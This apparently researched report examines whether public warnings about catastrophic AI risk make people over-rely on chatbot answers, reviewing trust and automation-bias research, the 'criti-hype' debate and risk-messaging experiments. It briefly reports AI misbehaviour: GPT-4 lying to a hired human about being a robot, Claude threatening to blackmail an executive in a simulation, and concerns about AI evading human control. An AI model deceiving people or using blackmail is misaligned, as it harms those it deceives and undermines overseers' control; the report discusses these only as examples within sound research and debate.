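# Does warning that AI is powerful make people trust its answers too much?

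## Capability, reliability, trust and reliance

Risk advocacy is public communication that aims to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Much of it dwells on how capable the technology is, or soon will be. Some critics object that this amounts to praise. A more specific worry is that people who use AI every day may come away believing that it is extraordinarily powerful, and then accept chatbot answers they ought to check.

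Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure reads in the morning that AI may soon escape human control. That evening they have a headache and ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the tablets. The article might make them more likely to accept the answer, if they assume that a machine able to outwit governments must know about ibuprofen, or less likely, if they don't want medical advice from something dangerous. It might also have no effect, because they have forgotten it by then.

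### Four things that move separately

Everyday talk about "trusting AI" mixes several ideas. *Capability* is the best an AI system can do on a task, and *perceived capability* is what a person believes it can do. *Reliability* is how often the system is right on the tasks a person uses it for. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the system will serve a person well when they depend on it. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting or acting on the system's output.

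Capability, reliability, trust and reliance can each change while the others stay the same. A developer can release a model that proves harder theorems than its predecessor but answers questions about drug interactions no better. Its capability has risen, but its reliability for someone asking about ibuprofen has not. Reliability can also fall with the system unchanged, if that person asks instead about a rarely prescribed heart drug or forgets to mention a kidney condition. Trust can drop suddenly because a friend describes a bad answer. Reliance can rise without any rise in trust, for example when the pharmacy is closed and the chatbot is the only source of advice available. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

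Even when an AI system is far more capable than its users, access to it may not improve their work. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who had access to the model did not do significantly better than doctors without it. That model is long out of date, but a stronger one would not by itself close the gap between what a system can do and what people get out of it.

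*Overreliance* means accepting wrong outputs, and it is *uncritical* when the person does not check them. Someone who checks a wrong answer to the ibuprofen question against the leaflet, but misreads the leaflet and accepts the answer, has overrelied, though not uncritically. *Underreliance* means rejecting correct outputs.

### Calibrated trust

The standard account of how trust relates to reliance, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), predates chatbots by almost two decades. It reviews research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and explains why people sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of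 the benefit.

Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, and trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The breakfast article can lead the reader to accept a wrong answer by this route only if it changes what the reader believes about AI, that belief raises trust in this chatbot for this sort of question, and that trust determines what the reader does about the tablets.

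Lee and See call trust well *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and tends to produce misuse, while distrust falls short of it and tends to produce disuse. (They write "capabilities", but performance in use is what matters to an operator, and that is closer to reliability.) A match on average is not enough, so they add two properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in performance. Someone who feels much the same about an excellent system and a mediocre one has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Calibrated trust in the full sense therefore matches reliability task by task. The person with the headache might reasonably trust a chatbot much more on common painkillers than on an unusual combination of heart drugs.

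This suggests a limit on what a general warning can do. "AI is dangerous" and "AI is astonishingly capable" both describe the whole technology rather than any particular function. Either could change how much a person trusts AI overall, but neither helps them decide which answer to doubt.

Lee and See also distinguish three bases of trust: *performance* (what the automation does and how well), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it, and whether its aims fit the user's). A warning that AI may escape human control bears on at least two of these in opposite directions, because it implies that the system performs very well but casts doubt on its purpose. Their framework does not show which effect would be larger.

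### Automation bias

Research on *automation bias* shows how overreliance happens in practice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes the usual definition, the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads people to make errors of omission, missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, following a machine's wrong recommendation.

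Their own experiment is similar to the ibuprofen case. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one drug that would have been a clear mistake to prescribe. With no automatic alerts, students missed the mistake in 49.1% of cases, and correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software did not flag the real mistake and flagged a safe drug instead, students missed the mistake in 77.8% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% with no alerts. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against the drug reference built into the system.

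The same pattern holds among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with similar results for chatbots, in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT on six fictional cases. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

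These experiments show that many people accept wrong advice from machines, including people with training and a reason to be careful, so overreliance can occur without risk advocacy. None of the experiments varied what people had heard about AI's dangers, so they leave open whether risk advocacy adds to overreliance.

Alberdi (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because several different mechanisms lead people to go along with a faulty aid, and a remedy such as more training will not address all of them. In this report, *overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, whatever the cause.

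### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Even if too much trust leads people to accept wrong answers, making them more suspicious may not be an improvement, as an invented example shows.

An assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. At first, a user accepts 76 of the right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Then a warning makes the user more suspicious of every answer, and they accept only 60 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. The last row of the table adds a different warning, which helps the user recognise the kinds of question the assistant gets wrong.

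| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 76 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 94 | 19.1% |
| After a warning that breeds general suspicion | 60 (75%) | 14 (70%) | 74 | 18.9% |
| After a warning that helps the user spot errors | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74 | 2.7% |

A user who becomes generally suspicious accepts 4 fewer wrong answers but also rejects 16 more correct ones. The user is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the acceptance rates for the two is 5 percentage points both before the warning (95% against 90%) and after it (75% against 70%). An answer the user accepts is about as likely to be wrong as before.

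The overall acceptance rate cannot distinguish blanket suspicion from good judgement. The user's rate has fallen from 94% to 74%, which is closer to the assistant's accuracy of 80%, so a measure that compares only these totals would still record an improvement. But the user in the last row also accepts 74 answers and makes a seventh as many errors.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the stakes. If a rejected answer leaves the user with nothing, general suspicion helps only when accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as losing a right one. That may well be true for drug interactions. If the user who rejects an answer calls a pharmacist instead, losing the 16 answers does little harm beyond the time spent. Lower trust can therefore be prudent without being better calibrated.

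Plain acceptance rates have another weakness, which Schemmer and colleagues set out to repair. A person who "accepts" a right answer may have held the same view already, in which case the machine merely confirmed it. Their method therefore has people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and it counts only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. It yields two numbers:

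- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Suppose that the user in the example, who has not yet been warned, initially had the right answer to 50 of the 80 questions that the assistant got right. If the user switched to the assistant's answer on 26 of the other 30, relative AI reliance is 26/30, or 0.87. Suppose too that the user initially had the right answer to 8 of the 20 questions that the assistant got wrong, and kept it on 2 of them. Relative self-reliance is then 2/8, or 0.25. Acceptance rates of 95% and 90% made the user look almost equally compliant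 with good and bad advice, but the new measures show that the user switched more often when the advice corrected a wrong answer (87%) than when it replaced a right one (75%).

The method works better in a laboratory than in everyday use, because someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen often has no earlier answer of their own. It has still shown that some apparent gains don't help people reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% of the time with explanations, 40.0% without).

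When doctors trusted an AI assistant less, they accepted less of its bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice, much as in the invented example. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors work through 30 diagnoses each with a simulated AI assistant, learn the correct answer after every case, and rate their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When trust was high, the doctors wrongly accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses, against 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. The study measured trust but did not assign it, so other things may have changed along with it.

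### Why a trust questionnaire cannot replace the count

Asking people how much they trust AI is easy, and many studies measure only that. These self-reports carry some information, as the results above show, but they cannot replace counting how many wrong AI answers people accept. The clearest demonstration of this is an old one.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes students doing a simulated flight task with a computer aid that called out events and recommended responses. The aid gave correct directives 94% of the time, but the students later estimated about 82%, so they would have seemed slightly too distrustful on a questionnaire. In practice, they relied on it too much. On the six occasions when the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, they followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate. Only one participant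 never followed it on those occasions.

Reliance can also change when reported trust does not, so a survey of trust alone can miss the change. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that either did or did not highlight the words behind its verdict. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), but relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlighting and 29.6% without.

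People who trust AI more tend to follow its advice more, but the link is loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed an AI's advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. That measure combined good and bad advice. In an experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation unexpectedly caught more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, and they also hold that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

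Part of the reason is that trust is only one cause of accepting a wrong answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that people may also accept bad advice by mistake, or because they would rather not be responsible for the decision. The other part is that a trust score is one number for a whole system, while the harm comes from particular answers. Two people can both rate their trust 5 out of 7 even though one accepts every answer and the other checks anything about dosage.

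When the output is a page of text, researchers have to decide what makes up one answer before they can count how many wrong answers people accept. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write customer-support replies with help from a language model, and found that they often added the model's text to their own already correct answers, even when the two conflicted. The person with the headache could likewise believe the chatbot about ibuprofen, ignore what it wrote about the dose, and half-remember a caution about kidneys.

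## The charge that warnings about AI advertise it

The suspicion that alarm about a technology helps to sell it is older than ChatGPT. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a promoter's account of what a technology can do but calls it terrible instead of marvellous. AI was one of several examples, and Vice's introduction to a podcast with Vinsel also listed social media and "biogenetics".

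The writer Cory Doctorow adopted the word the same year. Belshaw explains in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* that one of Doctorow's targets is the claim that Meta, Facebook's owner, has something close to a "mind-control ray" for making people buy things. On this view, campaigners who denounce the ray are helping Meta pitch to investors, who will pay for a share in it.

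In 2023 critics applied the argument to AI. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the letter criti-hype in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They objected that the letter took OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value, and so helped companies by presenting them as "creators of otherworldly tools".

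The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that warnings about AI advertise it. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast from autumn 2025, Bender called "doomerism" another kind of AI hype, because anyone who warns that a system could kill us all is also saying that it is very powerful. In her view, "doomers" and "boosters" both hold that AI is imminent and inevitable, "with just a different twist at the end". In spring 2026 the BBC ran an article headed "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". The Tech Policy Lab's summary, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), quotes Bender telling the BBC that the warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

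A month later, in *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport criticized as "doom trolling" a report that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had just published on AI systems that might one day build their own successors. Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick paper, with animations, on the danger that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, and then continuing to sell them. If the companies believe their warnings, Newport argues, they should stop at once, and if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

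### Sales, distraction and credulity

These critics make several charges, often together. A writer in Raconteur, for example, argues both that fearmongering keeps "the hype up and cash flowing" and that the real problems meanwhile go largely unchallenged.

The *sales charge* is that warnings make AI products look powerful and so attract customers and investors. It spread in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted a public warning of human extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post for a gaffe or a "calculated dose of fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* adds a political version, in which executives scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write.

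The *distraction charge* is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hanna and Bender make it in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing present harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* contrasts AI executives, who point to future threats, with tobacco companies, which defended themselves by asking for more evidence of current harm. Experiments can test the distraction charge, and the next section describes one.

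The *credulity charge* is that warnings lead users to believe more of what chatbots tell them. It is the only one of the three charges that concerns overreliance, and it could be true or false regardless of the other two. Warnings could make listeners credulous even if they came from a sincere campaigner with no product, and a cynical executive could raise the share price while frightening people away from chatbots. The sales and credulity charges both depend on the audience concluding that AI is powerful, but someone can buy Anthropic shares because of that belief and still ask a pharmacist rather than a chatbot about ibuprofen.

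Warnings could also increase the total harm by attracting more users, even if they don't make anyone more trusting. If the warnings make people curious and twice as many try a chatbot, users will accept roughly twice as many wrong answers in total, even though each person checks as carefully as before. This effect would come from publicity, so ordinary advertising would produce it too.

### What critics have argued about users

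These critics give the least argument for the credulity charge. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making it in the AI Snake Oil post, where they name overreliance and automation bias as the real reason that language models spread misinformation. Their example is the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Further on, they accuse the pause letter of exaggerating what AI can do. But they present overreliance as a harm that the letter leaves out, and do not argue that the letter makes it worse.

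Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls frightening anecdotes "the best advertising money can't buy" and describes a public "awed and afraid", marvelling at what AI can do. Near the end, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says one of two big concerns about AI is that people trust these systems with things they shouldn't. "We overestimate their capabilities," she says, but she doesn't blame the overestimate on warnings.

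*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT came to be so hyped, is the closest thing to a scholarly statement of this charge. Bareis read the websites of six chatbot makers, the public comments of 17 prominent figures in technology and 86 *New York Times* articles, and identified talk of apocalypse as one of four elements that built up the hype. The study also asserts that what such figures write about chatbots influences how much users trust the chatbots. That may well be right, but Bareis collected no data on users.

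Critics also use the word "trust" loosely. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the companies' alarming talk about AI "a way to manufacture public trust". But a reader could easily trust a company's intentions without trusting its chatbot's answer about blood-pressure tablets, or the reverse.

### The replies

Much of the defence concerns motive. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because these concerns go back decades, to well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the same testimony, on openparliament.ca, Krueger conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype up their products. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the race to build superhuman AI, answer the charge in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on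 the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that OpenAI's Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in 2015, but gave Congress a milder list in 2023 that included privacy and cybersecurity. An executive who used extinction as a sales pitch would hardly have dropped it in front of that audience. (Hanna and Bender read Altman's testimony differently. For them, the remark that AI could go "quite wrong" was an allusion to extinction.)

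Not everyone who sells AI warns about it. Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos have both dismissed fears of an AI takeover, although Meta and Amazon sell AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, Newport still thought the fears groundless. But after talking to people connected with the companies, Newport had come to believe that sincere commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. To explain why people would keep building something they sincerely fear, one reader of Newport's June essay pointed to fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s, which also knew that their business posed grave risks but kept going because it was profitable.

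Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says that for the worst independent campaigners, panic is the product and the main source of income. That may be true of some, but a nonprofit that lives on donations gains from fear of AI, not from people believing ChatGPT.

All of this concerns whether warnings are meant to sell AI, and it has almost no bearing on whether they make people trust AI too much, because a listener's beliefs do not depend on what the speaker privately wanted. Speakers with no commercial interest in AI might do more than companies to make it seem capable, since nobody suspects them of a sales pitch.

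Another reply is that the claims about capability may be true, and this reply is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still reported in April that most AI experts thought doomsday forecasts overestimated the existing technology. But even if the forecasts are wrong, criticism that depends on AI being weak is now much harder to defend.

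Individual stories can still mislead when the general picture is right. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, went online, hired a human to solve it and lied about being a robot. The Quanta Magazine essay checks this account against the transcripts. The model came up with the lie itself, but the researchers had instructed it to hire someone, told it to use a false name, given it a credit card and stepped in when it lost track of the task.

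Even true claims about AI's power can make people trust its answers too much, though. Someone who learns that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies may wrongly conclude that it can be relied on for drug interactions. The question of whether advocates should soften true claims to prevent this belongs with the discussion of when greater reliance is justified.

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer think the whole debate focuses on technical objections to AI when the important ones are political. They define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't, so calling a claim hype is a technical objection. If all the hype vanished, they write, "hardly any problem would be solved". One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech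 it dislikes. The software surely flags the wrong people, but that hardly hinders the policy, because others learn from each wrongful case to keep quiet. Similarly, employers can hold down wages by threatening to replace staff with AI, even if the AI would do a worse job.

They may be right about priorities, and they agree that false claims need correcting. But their argument doesn't address the narrower point that a person with a headache is better off knowing how often the chatbot is wrong. They also observe that a boast about AI's power sounds like an advertisement to investors and a threat to workers, so the same sentence may not affect every listener in the same way.

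### What the warnings assert

The remaining reply is that risk advocates hardly flatter AI, since they keep saying that nobody understands it well or knows how to control it. How much this helps depends on the wording of actual warnings, so the table classifies sentences from three warnings published in 2026. It also includes the website of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book came out in 2025, as an example from campaigners outside the companies. The three warnings are Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself*, which provoked Newport; a Fox News interview with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, which The Daily Wire quotes; and Hubinger's warning, as Fortune (2026) reports it.

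| Source | Statement | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025 | Power |
| | AI will probably become "much more capable in coming years" | Power |
| | "We are not there yet" (on AI that builds its own successors) | A limit on power |
| | Such AI "might increase the risks of humans losing control" | Danger |
| Coxon, September | AI is "basically out of science fiction" | Power |
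| | It is "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created" | Danger |
| Hubinger, September | The chance of human extinction within a decade is above 10% | Danger |
| | Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems | Unreliability (of control) |
| If Anyone Builds It | AI is likely to pursue ends that nobody intended | Unreliability (of aims) |
| | Superintelligent machines will have "a means to kill us all" | Power and danger |

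Sorting the statements takes some judgement, because calling AI dangerous usually implies that it is powerful. Still, two of these ten statements do describe a kind of unreliability, so the defenders have a point. But neither is a claim that AI gives wrong answers to ordinary questions. A system could pursue aims that nobody intended and still answer every question about ibuprofen doses correctly, so a reader could accept all ten statements and have no more reason to check a dose.

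Anthropic's sentences are also the most hedged of the set, and people who retell them tend to drop the hedges. The Council on Foreign Relations summarised the June report as a warning that the next breakthrough, perhaps two years away, could produce a model "so powerful that it evades human control entirely". Anthropic had written that full self-improvement was "not inevitable" and "might" raise the risk of losing control. Bode complains that headlines similarly had Anthropic calling for a pause, when the company had written only that a slowdown would probably be a good thing if the world could arrange an effective one. Most people encounter warnings about AI risk through retellings like these, so an experiment that uses the original text may understate how powerful the public is told AI is.

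### The four-premise argument

None of the critics above sets out, step by step, how a warning about catastrophe would lead someone to accept a wrong answer about ibuprofen. The credulity charge needs four premises:

1. Risk advocacy raises its audience's estimate of AI's ability.
2. That estimate carries over to the tasks for which people use chatbots.
3. People who expect more ability accept more answers, wrong ones included.
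4. The alarm in the message does not cancel this.

If all four hold, risk advocacy raises overreliance. Each is a claim about how people behave, and each could turn out to be false.

The first premise would be doubtful if people randomly assigned to read a risk message rated AI's ability no higher afterwards than people who read something else. Ratings might not rise because some readers already think AI immensely powerful, which leaves little room for an increase. Others may not believe the message. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Americans who hear that today's AI will transform their lives, look at their own experience with it and wonder what the fuss is about. People who think the warnings are marketing also have a reason to discount them, so the charge that warnings advertise AI, if enough people believe it, weakens the charge that they make people trust AI too much.

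Evidence against the second premise would be a finding that warnings change readers' beliefs only about what the warnings describe. Readers might come to think AI better at hacking or writing software, but no better at medical questions. They might also distinguish future systems from current ones. Anthropic's sentences about losing control concern systems that do not exist yet, and Coxon was talking about what AI could become by the end of the decade. A reader can take both entirely seriously without changing their opinion of the chatbot on their phone. To test this, researchers would have to ask about particular everyday tasks, because a single question about how capable "AI" is would miss these distinctions.

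The third premise links belief to behaviour, so questionnaires alone cannot test it. It would be false if people who expected more of a system accepted no more of its wrong answers than people who expected less. If they also accepted more of its right answers, their extra reliance would only help them.

It would count strongly against the fourth premise if frightened readers accepted no more wrong answers than other readers, even though they think AI is more capable. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* suggests that warnings have made the public hostile to the industry. Founders told people that AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. But people who are hostile to an industry do not always distrust its products when they want a quick answer about a headache, just as people grumble about search engines and still click on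 the first result. The premise needs a separate test that measures what people do with AI's answers.

The size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a message raises readers' estimate of AI's ability by 10 points on a 100-point scale, that half of this increase carries over to health questions, and that each extra point there leads them to accept 0.4 percentage points more of a chatbot's wrong answers. Together, these effects raise acceptance of wrong answers by 10 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 percentage points. If the alarm in the same message lowers acceptance by 3 points, readers end up accepting slightly fewer wrong answers than before, even though the first three premises are all true. Real effects may not combine so neatly, but an effect that depends on several partial steps tends to be much weaker than the strongest of them.

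To test the whole argument directly, researchers could show some people a message about catastrophic AI risk and others an unrelated text, give everyone the same chatbot answers, including some known to be wrong, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted. No one appears to have published such an experiment, so for now each premise has to be judged separately, mostly using studies designed to answer other questions.

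## Whether risk messages raise estimates of AI's ability

Several studies have found that people who read or watch a warning about AI catastrophe come to think catastrophe is more likely. The first of the argument's four premises requires that they also come to think AI is more capable, which researchers have hardly studied.

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether messages about catastrophic risk raise people's estimates of AI's ability. Researchers could run one by asking people who had just read a warning and people who had not how many of 100 questions about drug interactions they would expect a chatbot to get right.

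### Estimates of danger go up

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event, which included a long conversation in which Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The largest average increase, 12 percentage points, was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate.

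These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree with it, and there was no comparison group. The bigger problem for the first premise is that the questionnaire covered only the probability of catastrophe, people's confidence in that estimate and whether the risk should be a global priority. It had no questions about what AI can do, whether its answers deserve trust or how people use it.

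A larger study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, has the same gap. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch adults one news item each, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears or a short explainer from Vox. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, *AI X-risk in the News*, the Observatory found the largest rise, 11 percentage points, after an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time. The follow-up asked about trust in the news outlet, but not in AI.

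Neither of the Observatory's studies had a control group, so some people may have raised their estimates simply because they could tell what the survey was about. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, describes a better-designed experiment, which randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article on AI risk. In all three articles, people read that AI seems to be advancing rapidly and that future systems may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The frightening version raised the share of people who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%.

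Those articles made the kind of claim that the first premise is about, so a single question about AI's ability would have tested it. Johanna instead reports perceived risk, support for regulation and for a six-month pause, and plans to read or talk more about the dangers. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, which limited its effect on how risky they thought AI was. This bears on the premise indirectly, because if readers also doubted the article's claims about AI's power, their estimate of AI's ability may not have risen much.

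Other tests of risk messages measure similar outcomes. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, for which 1,794 people read stories about harm from AI, mainly measured concern. So did a Clearer Thinking survey that described 16 worries about AI to 403 people, either briefly or at greater length. *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot with 100 people, also measured support for regulation, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is about mobilising the public. Many of these researchers wanted to learn how to persuade people, and for that purpose it hardly matters how accurate readers think ChatGPT is.

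### What AI is "capable of causing"

The largest experiments come closer to testing this. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts, all on either existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

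These experiments mainly tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and they found little support for it. People who saw headlines about extinction became more worried about catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they worried less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause these present harms than a catastrophe. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts this as evidence against a simple version of the charge, but points out that talk of extinction could still divert research funding or regulators' attention without changing what individual readers worry about.

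Hoes and Gilardi also measured "capability", by which they meant AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm. Headlines about existential risk raised it by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which it rose by 0.31 points. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and they adjusted for the number because with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the two results on the five-point scale were still significant, but the result on the ten-point scale was not.

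This modest effect, about a quarter of a point, doesn't clearly support the first premise, because the question didn't measure ability alone. Participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could give a high rating because they think AI is brilliant, or because they expect a government to put unreliable software in charge of its missiles. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledged part of this problem after the first experiment, writing that the item may mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the later experiments they added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but those don't isolate ability either.

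The problem is even clearer with present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. People who rate AI as highly capable of producing these are describing a fault. A reader could give AI a higher rating on that scale while becoming less inclined to believe a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen.

Even if the ratings do reflect ability, the effect was mostly confined to the subject of the headlines. The extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, where the increase was not statistically significant after the adjustment. This is some evidence against the second premise, which depends on beliefs about AI's power carrying over to ordinary tasks.

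Two other measures might have been more useful. In the second experiment, the researchers asked about the "perceived power of AI", but the article gives no result for it. They also asked how capable AI is of bringing benefits, which is closer to what a chatbot user cares about. The article plots those ratings for each group, but the regressions it reports cover only the two kinds of risk. None of the 19 outcomes it lists measures trust in AI's answers or use of AI.

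### Expected progress, and trust

The closest test of the first premise is a side experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. To check that reading could shift opinions within one session, the researchers gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on a simulation in which its Claude model threatened to blackmail an executive. One passage compared AI's likely power with that of nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the 97 readers who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

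Before and after reading the packet, participants chose between statements about how AI would compare with doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, such as "human doctors will still be better" and AI "will be as good as or better". They answered the same question about teachers, and also said whether they would prefer an AI doctor or teacher and whether AI would replace human experts and human contact. The combined score for these six items showed no sign of change. The researchers report a Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no change, meaning the answers were about seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as if it had one.

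After reading the packet, people were much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change, and less confident that testing can make AI safe. If the first premise is right, we would expect people who reacted this strongly to raise their expectations of AI doctors too, at least a little.

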